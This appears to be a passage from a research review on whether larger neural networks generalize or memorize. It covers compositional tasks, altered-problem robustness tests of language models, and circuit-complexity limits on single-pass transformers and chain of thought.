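Redhardt and colleagues built tasks out of modules. Each module was a small set of weights, and a task combined a few of them into a network whose outputs the learner had to reproduce. Sixteen modules taken three at a time give 560 choices, and the modules could vary in strength. The team used ordinary networks that had no special provision for combining parts. They trained the networks on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest.

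When the training data included enough different combinations, larger networks did consistently better on combinations held out of training. In the main comparison, the trained networks accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether they received the list of modules, a sentence naming them, or just a few examples of the task. Some of these formats required a larger network than others.

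The number of combinations helps explain why. There are 8,008 ways to choose six modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32, so a table listing every combination would have to grow more than a hundredfold. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network that combines the modules can do with far slower growth, because doubling the modules at most roughly doubles the neurons it needs. The proof shows that such a network exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, though in their experiments training usually did.

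Networks failed when the training data had gaps. They could not use a module that never appeared, and they did badly when some groups of modules appeared only among themselves or when a few modules were very rare. More copies of the same combinations would not have fixed this. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reach a similar conclusion about images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, where the variety of the data, rather than its quantity, improved generalization to new combinations.

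Larger networks do not always do better, even on tasks built from parts. *COGITAO* (2025) tested Redhardt and colleagues' claim on visual puzzles that combine simple transformations, using networks of 1, 5 and 25 million parameters. Each network trained on 100,000 examples, and the larger ones did no better on unfamiliar combinations of transformations. Visual tasks may be different, or the examples may not have covered enough combinations, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

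### Why rare tasks need large networks

The study by Huang and colleagues comes closest to the way developers train language models. It starts from the kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of about 2.17 for a network of 1 billion parameters even after training on unlimited text, and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, after 1.4 trillion tokens. If the formula holds that far out, which Huang and colleagues admit it may not, there is something in the text that the small network never learns, but we can't tell from the losses what it is.

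They argue that a network with limited room keeps whatever reduces its loss the most. In a simplified model, they proved that a network with room for N features (the internal quantities it uses to make predictions) keeps the N most useful ones. A feature's usefulness is how often its task occurs times how much the feature helps with that task. Suppose one task makes up half of the data and another makes up 1%, and in both tasks the first feature helps by 1 unit, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/9, and so on. The rare task's first feature has a usefulness of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, while the common task's seventh has 0.5/49, or slightly more than 0.01. A network with room for seven features therefore uses all of them for the common task, and it needs room for an eighth before it keeps any for the rare one.

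The order of training makes this worse. A small network learns something from a rare example, but the common examples that follow overwrite it before the next rare one arrives. A larger network soon makes few errors on the common tasks, so their updates become weak and what it learns from the rare examples can build up. Huang and colleagues tested this by lengthening the gaps between rare examples while keeping their total number the same. Longer gaps hurt the small networks much more than the large ones.

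They then trained language models on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks: modular addition and comparing tokens according to a hidden order. They held out half of each task's 10,000 possible cases. The frequency of the tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch of training text to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at rates where smaller models could not, and they solved held-out cases as well as the training examples. On modular addition, only the larger models grokked, and only when the task was fairly common.

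The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes memorization in this study as a prerequisite for generalization. Huang and colleagues say more cautiously that memorization can support the learning of abstractions, since a network that retains examples for longer has more to compare. Either way, the contrast between storing examples and learning rules seems too sharp, because extra capacity for examples may be part of how a network learns the rule.

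Barron and White's results hint at the same competition. When they trained their networks on arithmetic and capital cities together, none solved the held-out sums, and the smallest, which had been perfect when trained on arithmetic alone, fell to 31% on addition. A small network that can learn one rule well may struggle when it has to learn something else too.

### What separates the results

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Larger networks memorized examples at the expense of learning the rule when there was little data and training repeated it many times, but they did better on new cases when the data were varied and training kept adding new samples.

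Variety matters because a table needs more capacity as the examples become more varied, while a rule needs about the same amount. Storing Barron and White's 196 expressions takes little capacity, but storing a large share of 906,192 combinations takes much more. The effect of longer training is less consistent. With more passes over the same data, Power and colleagues' networks eventually learned a rule, but Wang and colleagues' overfitted. Weight decay may explain some of this difference. The tasks may too, because modular arithmetic follows one exact rule, while a knowledge graph contains many links that no rule predicts.

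The ratio of capacity to data is informative but does not determine whether a network learns the rule. By the 3.6-bit figure, Barron and White's largest network could store its training answers tens of thousands of times over and never found the rule, while Nanda and colleagues' network could store its answers about 30 times over and did find it. With ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that networks began to improve on new text only once the training data exceeded their capacity, perhaps because they could no longer store examples separately and had to use what the examples shared. Song and Ye's networks did not have to run out of capacity first.

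All four studies leave the distribution view's central claim mostly unchallenged. Their held-out cases combined digits, entities, modules or tokens that had already appeared in training. Generalization broke down when Barron and White tried larger numbers and when Redhardt and colleagues left a module out.

### Which conditions resemble frontier pretraining

The most capable models usually train on far more text than they could store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about 29 billion bits. Even if each token carried only one bit of new information, the text would contain more than 500 times as much. Most of the text is also new to the model when it trains on it, because developers have generally made only one or a few passes over their data.

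In both respects, pretraining resembles the experiments by Redhardt and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues more than those by Barron and White, so we shouldn't expect a frontier model to get worse at arithmetic because it has too many parameters. But the evidence is still limited in scale. The largest network in any of the four studies had 4 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues did not test models trained for much longer than is usual for their size.

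A ratio that is favorable for the whole text can also be unfavorable for particular skills. A large model may be trained on billions of everyday sentences but only 200 examples of some obscure procedure, which it can easily store. For that procedure, the model is much like Barron and White's networks, except that it may be able to use what it learned from related skills. Larger networks should retain such examples better, but whether they learn the rule depends on how varied the examples are.

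Coverage is harder to judge for web data. Redhardt and colleagues could check that every module appeared in training and that the modules were well mixed. Nobody can check this for the web, because there is no list of the parts that make up human reasoning.

As fresh text runs short, developers may make more passes over the same data. That would bring pretraining closer to the setting in which Wang and colleagues saw overfitting, and in which Kim and colleagues needed much stronger weight decay to keep larger networks improving. When developers know which skill they want, they can add more examples of it to the training text instead of enlarging the network. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be the more efficient way to teach it.

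## Do larger models hold up better when familiar problems are altered?

Researchers can hold cases out of a small network's training data, but only the developer can do this with a commercial language model. Outsiders instead take a kind of problem that is almost certainly common in the training data, keep its logic, and change its surface details or one of its conventions. A model that has learned the procedure should do about as well as before, while one that relies on memorized answers or familiar wording should do worse. If size brings general reasoning, this drop in accuracy should shrink as models grow.

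### One sum in two bases

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example of 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, gives 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1, does the same, so the answer is 100. A model that answers 89 has ignored the change of base and given a number that isn't valid in base 9, because it contains a 9.

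The procedure is the same in both bases, but this sum involves two carries in base 9 and none in base 10. A fair test therefore requires checking that the altered problems are no harder than the originals.

Whether larger models hold up better also depends on how one measures the drop, because a weak model has less accuracy to lose. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models on problems with made-up rules that contradict what they have learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The larger model lost more percentage points, but both kept about 55% of their original accuracy, and the larger one still did better on the altered problems.

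### Early tests, from 2023 and 2024

The best-known results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on altered versions of 11 kinds of task. For example, they changed the base in two-digit addition and swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game. They also asked each model a much easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that it had understood the new convention.

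The models usually beat chance on the altered tasks but did much worse than on the originals. They added better in bases 8 and 16, which are fairly common, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap between its addition in base 10 and in other bases but did not close it. Yet models that did well on the original tasks mostly also did well on the altered ones, so Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They could not study the effect of size because the developers had not disclosed how large the models were.

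In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) compared models of different sizes. They took 1,000 Python functions and added a line at the top of each that swaps the names of two built-in commands. Normally `len` measures the length of something and `print` displays it, so `print(len(x))` displays the length of x. After the swap, the correct code for this is `len(print(x))`. They compared the probabilities each model gave to a correct and an incorrect version of the whole function.

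Every model gave the incorrect version the higher probability. In two families, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's text-based GPT-3, larger models favored it more strongly. The trend was mostly flat in a family trained on code, and unclear in Google's FLAN-T5. When the team asked chat models to choose between the two versions, Anthropic's were right 10% to 18% of the time, with the larger one ahead, and OpenAI's were right less than 4% of the time. The paper's title is therefore too general. In the paper, "model size" also covers both parameters and training data, so the results do not isolate the effect of parameters.

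In 2024 researchers turned to GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level word problems. GSM1k consists of new problems in the same style, while GSM-Symbolic changes the names and numbers in existing problems or adds one or two conditions. *Reason from Future* (2025) describes the GSM-Symbolic result as a significant loss of accuracy in all models.

That result has not held up well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect in only eight. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

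More recent models still lose accuracy on other tests of this kind. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten frontier models on two sets of office-style tasks done with software tools, changing one thing at a time. All ten did worse on the altered versions of both sets, and models with identical scores on the original tasks sometimes lost very different amounts.

### Causal questions without familiar names

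In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested 14 models, from 3.8 billion to about a trillion parameters, on questions about cause and effect, and replaced meaningful words with placeholders such as X1. One question states that an alarm rings for 42% of people who do not drink coffee and 66% of those who do, then asks whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely. In the altered version, the alarm becomes X1 and "drinking" becomes X2. The answer is still yes, because 66 is more than 42, but a model with 14 billion parameters switched from a confident yes to a hesitant no.

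The table shows average accuracy before and after the change. CLadder contains yes-or-no questions involving probabilities, and the table includes only the ones about the effects of an action. CRASS questions have four possible answers and are about what would have happened if something had been different. e-CARE tests common sense about causes.

| Questions | Models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters | Models of 70 billion or more |
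|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 61.8% → 54.2% | 64.2% → 57.5% |
| CRASS | 74.8% → 47.8% | 91.6% → 62.0% |
| e-CARE | 68.3% → 57.2% | 81.1% → 63.0% |

(The averages for smaller models on CRASS and e-CARE leave out one model that gave the same answer to everything.)

Yu and Zhou correctly conclude that going from 14 billion to 671 billion parameters does not close the gap. On two of the three sets, the average gap is wider for the larger models. But the larger models did better on the altered questions in every row. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, accuracy on the altered questions rose by seven to eight points on all three sets between 14 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models seem to benefit more from familiar wording and also to do better without it.

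Some of the altered questions are garbled or contain errors. The coffee question becomes "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?", which is hard to read. In another published example, freckles become X3 in the data, but the question asks about X2, which stands for something else. Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar cannot be the main cause of the gap, because the gap disappears on questions whose original wording already uses invented words. This is weak evidence, because the five models tested on those questions had little accuracy to lose. Two gave the same answer almost every time, and the other three scored near chance.

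In the main test, the models also had to answer at once, without writing out any steps. In a separate test on CLadder, Yu and Zhou used two prompts that asked the five smaller models to write out their steps. One prompt narrowed the average gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but only because accuracy fell further on the original questions than on the altered ones. With the other, almost half of the outputs contained no usable answer. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, had smaller gaps than the average large model on all three sets (3, 16 and 15 points, against 7, 30 and 18), but about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Five solved examples raised one 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the altered CLadder questions to 72%, above the 64% it had scored on the originals without examples, so at least some of the drop comes from how the researchers asked the questions.

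### Tests in which size narrows the gap

*Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for the compression view. The researchers asked each model to write thousands of example inputs for tasks such as sorting a list, and treated the numbers it produced, mostly below 100, as familiar. They then built lists of the same length from numbers between 0 and 9,999 that the model had not produced. They let the models work through each problem step by step.

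Their score is accuracy on unfamiliar numbers minus the drop in accuracy from familiar ones. A model that gets 90% right with familiar numbers and 70% with unfamiliar ones scores 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5. The columns below run from easier to harder tasks. The first includes sorting and finding two numbers with a given sum, and the others involve finding three or four.

| Model and parameters | Sorting and pairs | Three numbers | Four numbers |
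|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion | 0.23 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Qwen1.5, 110 billion | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.89 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

On the easier tasks, the largest models hardly depended on familiar numbers. On the harder ones, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse by this score than the 8-billion-parameter one, because its accuracy fell so much when the numbers were unfamiliar. The 405-billion-parameter version did far better than both. Qi and colleagues describe this as a peak in reliance on memorization that moves toward harder tasks as models grow. A model can rely on stored patterns only where it already has some success, so a growing gap between its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar numbers can be a stage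 in learning the procedure.

Factors other than size also mattered. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length and whose size is undisclosed, scored 0.98 and 0.95 on the two harder groups, well above the largest Llama. The unfamiliar numbers tended to be larger, as in GSM-Symbolic, so larger models may have done better partly because they are better at arithmetic with long numbers.

OpenAI's GPT-5 family shows a similar pattern. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tested how well models could work out what kinds of input and output a piece of code has, first with its usual names and then without them. GPT-5 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, all scored about 83% on the original code. Without the names, their scores fell to 52%, 48% and 41% respectively. Because all three started level, the smaller models lost more in both percentage points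 and proportion. But the paper infers that OpenAI trained the smaller versions to imitate the larger one, and that training, as well as their size, could make them rely more on surface clues.

How much size helps also depends on the alteration. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) altered the reasoning steps that models had to continue from. Larger models coped much better with arithmetic errors and somewhat better with unit-conversion mistakes. Size made almost no difference when the added steps were merely superfluous, because small models already handled those very well. *LPDS* (2026) searched for especially difficult variations that keep a problem's logic, and found that smaller models were generally less robust. But small Qwen models held up better than Llama models of similar size, so training matters too.

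Not every test favors larger models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes to the prompt could affect the scores of both a 4-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model as much as differences in question difficulty did. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models of up to 10 billion parameters beat those of 70 billion or more on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, by 66% to 42%. The researchers chose these 115 problems because the small models did better on them, so the size of that lead is unsurprising.

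### Chess positions far from known games

Chess positions can be made less familiar without changing the rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third came from standard openings that each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. They created another third by playing ten random moves per side and discarding any position in the database. For the rest, they placed up to ten pieces per side, plus the kings, at random on the board.

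When they did little or no reasoning before answering, all the models proposed illegal moves more often as the positions became less familiar. Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the standard openings, 8% of the positions after random moves and 52% of the scattered positions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 2%, 17% and 72%. An output limit cut off two-fifths of Claude's answers on the scattered positions, but excluding those, its rate was still 54%.

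Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their most robust evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. This is a fair argument against the idea that these models had fully mastered the rules, but legal moves can be harder to find when the pieces are scattered. In one published example, White's king is in check, which rules out most moves, and three models missed the check.

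The study also measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, counting an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average loss fell by 71% in standard openings but only 9% on scattered boards. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, it fell by 70% in standard openings and 6% on scattered boards. With little or no reasoning, these models' moves on scattered boards were no better than random, even when illegal moves were excluded.

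Yet these boards are hard even for a specialist. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, had an average loss nearly 14 times as high in its worst group of positions as in its best (54 versus 4). GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a loss about 16 times as high on scattered boards as in standard openings, so much of that relative gap may reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Leela's moves were still far better in absolute terms, and none were illegal.

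With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss per move fell by 77% in standard openings, or about 0.4 pawns, and by 65% on scattered boards, or about 5.5 pawns. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, which seems too strong given the larger absolute gain on scattered boards. They stress that each thousand tokens of reasoning brought a smaller percentage gain on those boards, but a percentage gain cannot exceed 100%, so dividing it by five times as many tokens almost guarantees a lower figure.

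### Hesitation and internal geometry

Two other 2026 studies bear on the effects of model size, although neither uses altered problems in the same sense. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave models a set of premises and asked separately whether a conclusion and its negation follow from them. They counted an answer as committed if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 60% on one question and a clearly lower probability on the other. The share of committed answers fell from 31% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 7% in the 3-billion-parameter version, while overall accuracy fell from 40% to 38%. Mohammad and Hasan conclude that the larger model had learned to hedge rather than to reason.

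"Hedging" may be the wrong word, because the larger model showed a strong bias toward no rather than reluctance to answer. It could answer only yes or no, and its average probability of yes was about 6%, so it was confidently answering no about both the conclusion and its negation. That is correct when the premises settle neither, but the larger model did it far too often. The models were small and had no room for written reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about frontier systems.

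Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared two Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A network represents its input as a long list of numbers, and Anderson counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in these lists. For legal questions, the count fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. It fell by 20% for code. It barely changed for science, from 237 to 235, and stayed at 501 for mathematics.

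Anderson interprets this to mean that scale restructures reasoning in some fields but not others. But the count uses the model's internal state at the end of the question, before it has written any reasoning. The count is also 501 for law in the smaller model and for mathematics in both models, which suggests that 501 is the highest value the method can produce. The models also come from different releases, and a simpler internal representation does not necessarily mean better answers to altered problems.

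### What a comparison of sizes has to hold fixed

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train networks of different sizes on the same text with the same method, then test them on the same altered problems and allow each the same amount of reasoning. None of the main studies does all of this.

| Study | What differs besides size | Room for written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Amount of training data | None in the main test |
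| Yu and Zhou | Developer, training and release date | None in the main test; some in side tests of the smaller models and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Qi and colleagues | Possibly training data, even within a family | Yes |
| Pleiss and colleagues | Model generation; sizes are undisclosed | Varied only for GPT-5 |
| Mohammad and Hasan | Little within Qwen2.5, by their account | None |
| Anderson | Release | Yes, but no test of altered problems |

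Training can matter as much as size. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) trained models further on altered programming problems. Doubling the number of these problems made the drop in accuracy on altered problems about 25% to 35% smaller in four of six models, with no added parameters. This helps with the kinds of alteration in the training set, which is not the same as general reasoning. *LANTERN* (2026) found that models trained further to follow instructions held up better than base models, and that a 14-billion-parameter model did notably badly despite its size. In *SciML Agents* (2025), the smallest model of a new generation often beat the largest of the previous one on mathematical tasks.

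How much a model reasons before answering can also reverse a ranking. *A2RBench* (2026) tested OpenAI models on 108 abstract puzzles. GPT-5 solved 38% of them using about 3,200 tokens per puzzle, and GPT-5 mini solved 33% using about 2,100. The newer GPT-5.4 solved only 23%, but it used about 1,000. It may have scored lower because it stopped sooner, not because it reasons worse. Token counts do not explain all the differences in score, since GPT-5.2 used as many as GPT-5.4 but solved only 18%.

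None of the studies in the table tested people on the same problems. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse in base 9 under time pressure, but would answer correctly with enough time to think and revise. That is plausible for addition, but less obviously so for a garbled question about X2 and coffee. Without human scores, a drop in accuracy shows that a model depends on familiar versions of a problem, but not that it depends on them more than a person would.

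## Which problems can a larger network not solve in a single pass?

Many of the tests with altered problems asked models to answer without writing out any steps. A network that answers this way can do only a limited amount of work in sequence, and most of the parameters developers add to enlarge it do not raise that limit. Computer scientists have proved what the limit implies for very long problems, and experiments with small networks suggest roughly where it starts to matter.

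### How a transformer computes

A transformer turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and sends all the lists through a stack of layers. One trip through the stack is called a pass. Each layer first uses attention to bring information into each list from other tokens (in most language models, only earlier ones), then transforms the result with a small network. A layer works on all tokens at the same time, so a text of 1,000 tokens goes through the same number of layers as a text of ten. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

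The layers run one after another because each uses the output of the one before, and developers set the number of layers before training. OLMo 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers. Llama 3.1 70B has ten times as many parameters but only 2.5 times as many layers, for a total of 80. The rest of the growth goes into width, which means longer lists of numbers for each token and usually more attention heads, the parts of a layer that each gather information differently. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters in each layer without adding any steps to the sequence.

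### The class TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0. These are problems that can be solved at every input length by circuits of threshold gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and outputs 1 if at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow only as a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. The depth, which is the longest chain of gates from input to output, may not grow at all.

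Many problems fit these conditions. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of a light switch that someone flips at some moments but not others. The order of the flips doesn't affect the switch's final position, so a circuit can count them all at once and check whether the total is odd.

The proof makes three assumptions about the network:

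- The number of layers stays the same however long the input is.
- The precision of each number inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This is generous to real networks, which use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond practical levels.
- The network does not read its own earlier output.

The result also concerns only exact solutions at every input length, so a network may still solve all the short cases, and possibly all the cases that anyone cares about. Showing that an everyday problem lies outside TC0 also requires an unproved conjecture. Most researchers believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If this and similar conjectures hold, no transformer can evaluate every logical formula or solve every system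 of linear equations in one pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallel processing, which also makes it practical to train on trillions of tokens. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have a similar weakness. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal later found such a weakness in state-space models such as Mamba, which compete with transformers. These models appear to carry a running memory from one token to the next, but common versions also stay within TC0. Simple recurrent networks actually process tokens one after another and do not have this limit, but they are much harder to train at scale.

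### Following five balls

The standard example of a problem outside TC0 (if TC0 and NC1 differ) is tracking five objects through a series of swaps. Balls A to E might start in cups 1 to 5, with a text listing which cups swap contents.

| Swap | Contents of cups 1 to 5 afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E |
| Cups 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Cups 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Cups 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

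Ball A ends up in cup 5. If the first two swaps had come in the opposite order, it would have ended up in cup 3. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to find the ball. Counting was enough for the light switch, but here the effect of each swap depends on the arrangement left by the previous ones.

Five is the smallest number of objects for which the problem is this hard. With five objects, according to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other problem in this family can be converted into one about rearranging objects. Merrill and colleagues find the same structure in a story whose characters trade coins, a program that repeatedly swaps its variables' values, and a chess game recorded only as each move's starting and ending squares. A network that cannot track the objects through a long enough series of rearrangements will also fail on some long enough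 stories, programs and games.

### Why width does not supply the missing steps

Although the swaps look strictly sequential, a network can combine them in parallel because two successive swaps amount to a single rearrangement. It can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all in the same layer. The next round combines the results in pairs. A series of 1,024 swaps takes ten rounds, and 2,048 swaps take eleven. A fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of rounds, but each additional round doubles the length the network can handle.

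Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can carry out this procedure with about four layers per round. A network with d layers can handle at least 2^((d−9)/4) tokens, which is about 54 tokens for 32 layers and 220,000 for 80. Moving from a small commercial model to a large one could therefore matter a great deal for this kind of problem, because it adds layers as well as width.

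They prove a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, a task that resembles following a chain of inferences. For a graph of 64 points, 32 layers are enough, and for about a billion points, 80 are enough. However, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens for a graph of n points, which is 262,144 for the smaller graph and about 10^27 for the larger one, so the 80-layer figure has no practical meaning.

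A wider layer does more work at once, but no part of that work can use the result of another. The network could save rounds by looking up several swaps together in a table, but the table grows tenfold with each added swap. Five cups allow ten different swaps, so a table of every series of six swaps has a million entries, and a table for twelve has a trillion. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a fixed-depth network stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any fixed power of the input length.

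Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on 100 million series of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the longest series on which each network was still at least 95% accurate. They then fitted one line to the networks that differed in depth and another to those that differed in width. The lines imply these lengths:

| Layers | Numbers per token | Longest series |
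|---|---|---|
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 24 | 512 | about 310 |

The second and third networks each have roughly four times as many parameters as the first. Using the extra parameters for width let the network handle seven more rearrangements, while using them for depth let it handle almost 290 more. A six-layer network would need about 700 trillion numbers per token to match the deep one if the line held that far, though nobody can test whether it does. The lines describe the best of several training runs at each setting, so an ordinary run may do worse.

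Some problems, including solving systems of linear equations, seem to have no shortcut like the pairing of swaps. Unless another widely held conjecture is false, the number of layers needed to solve them must grow faster than the logarithm of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that width may matter more than depth for problems that depend on knowledge or divide easily into independent parts.

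### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought provides more sequential steps without more layers. After the first swap, the network writes "C B A D E". These tokens become part of its input, so in the following passes it only has to apply the second swap to that arrangement. Even a shallow network can do this, and it can repeat the process for as long as there is room to write. The 2022 theorem does not apply, because the network now reads its own output.

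Writing five letters after each of 1,024 swaps takes 5,120 tokens, each of which requires its own pass, and the passes must run in sequence. At two operations per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters performs about 7 × 10^14 operations to write them. Very brief notes would not be enough in general. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the network remains within TC0 if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Following the balls with extra layers therefore takes less computation, but the number of layers is fixed in advance, while a chain of thought can grow with the problem.

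What the network writes also matters. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) trained four-layer networks of about a million parameters on strings of nested brackets. One task was to find the path to the most deeply nested pair, and the other was to find the largest group of neighboring empty pairs. Some networks learned to give the answer directly, while others learned to delete brackets step by step until only the answer was left.

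Writing the steps raised accuracy on the first task from 50.9% to 66.7% when the test strings were more deeply nested than any in training, and on the second task from 23.9% to 62.2% when the groups were larger than any in training. Networks that wrote dots in place of the steps scored 0% on both. The theory treats blank tokens as extra width, which would explain why dots did not help. But it does not predict that dots would do worse than no steps at all, so they probably also disrupted training.

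### What training finds

The theorems are about what a network could do with suitable parameters. Like Redhardt and colleagues' proof about modules, they do not guarantee that training will find those parameters.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) distinguishes what a network can do from what it learns to do in training more clearly than most studies. The networks received a list of facts and if-then rules and had to decide whether a given statement followed. Each network could either answer directly or write out the deductions first. The table shows accuracy on problems that required up to six rounds of deduction, like the training problems, but came from a different generator.

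| Layers | Attention heads | Direct answer | Written deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 85.7% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 11 | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 16 | 90.6% | 96.6% |
| 16 | 4 | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| 32 | 4 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 128 | 4 | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Adding heads helped somewhat, but direct answers never got above 93%. Adding layers almost closed the gap between direct and written answers. The network needed 48 layers, or eight per round of deduction, to keep the two within one percentage point of each other at every depth up to six.

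The extra layers helped only because of how Vompa and Tammet trained the networks. For each problem, a network learned to produce both the direct answer and the written deductions, without seeing one while it produced the other. When they trained networks without the written deductions, direct accuracy was 65.6% with 8 layers, 53.9% with 16 and 61.6% with 32, on questions where guessing gives about 50%. The deeper networks could have matched the 8-layer one if their additional layers had done nothing, so their lower scores came from training rather than a lack of capacity.

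*Beyond Memorization* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested networks on rows of black and white cells that change according to a rule, as Finzi and colleagues did, but with the rule hidden. Each network was given ten successive rows of 20 cells and had to predict a later row. Every cell's next color depended on its own color and those of the two neighbors on each side, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. None of the test rules had appeared in training, so the network had to work out each rule from the rows it was given.

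A four-layer transformer predicted the next row correctly 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 40% two steps ahead and below 25% three or four steps ahead. Making the network wider made little difference. Adding layers improved predictions three steps ahead up to about 12 layers, but predictions four steps ahead remained poor even with 16. A four-layer network trained to write out every intermediate row was more than 90% accurate up to four steps ahead.

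The TC0 limit cannot explain the failure at four steps, because it applies to inputs that keep growing, and these rows always had 20 cells. Sixteen layers are probably enough to work out the rule once and apply it four times. If so, the networks failed because training on final answers alone gave them too little guidance. Two other results fit this explanation. Letting a network reuse its layers added only about one step, while a network that could write tokens of its own choosing and was trained with rewards for correct final rows reached three steps.

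The same study gave language models an equivalent puzzle in words, about seven friends at a table who raise or lower their hands. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length, predicted 72% of rounds correctly one step ahead and 69% four steps ahead. A small decline would be expected from a model that can write down the intermediate rounds. The scores understate its ability because the program that read the answers extracted only about 80% of them correctly. With 20 friends and more complicated rules, none of the models (all from 2025 or earlier) reached 10%.

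### Problems longer than the training examples

Writing out steps removes the limit on sequential work, but the network still has to apply its procedure to problems longer than those it trained on. In Vompa and Tammet's experiment, an eight-layer network's accuracy fell on problems with 7 to 12 rounds of deduction, to 62.7% when it answered directly and 87.1% when it wrote out its steps. A 128-layer network scored 93.2% and 98.3% on these problems, but only 78.0% and 83.0% when they also contained up to twice as many statements as those in training.

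Writing out the steps sometimes lowers accuracy. Valle and Reid also tested their networks on strings that were less deeply nested than any in training. Reducing these strings to the answer takes more deletions than the networks had ever written, even though the strings look easier. Accuracy at finding the deepest path was 39.6% with direct answers and 21.6% with written steps.

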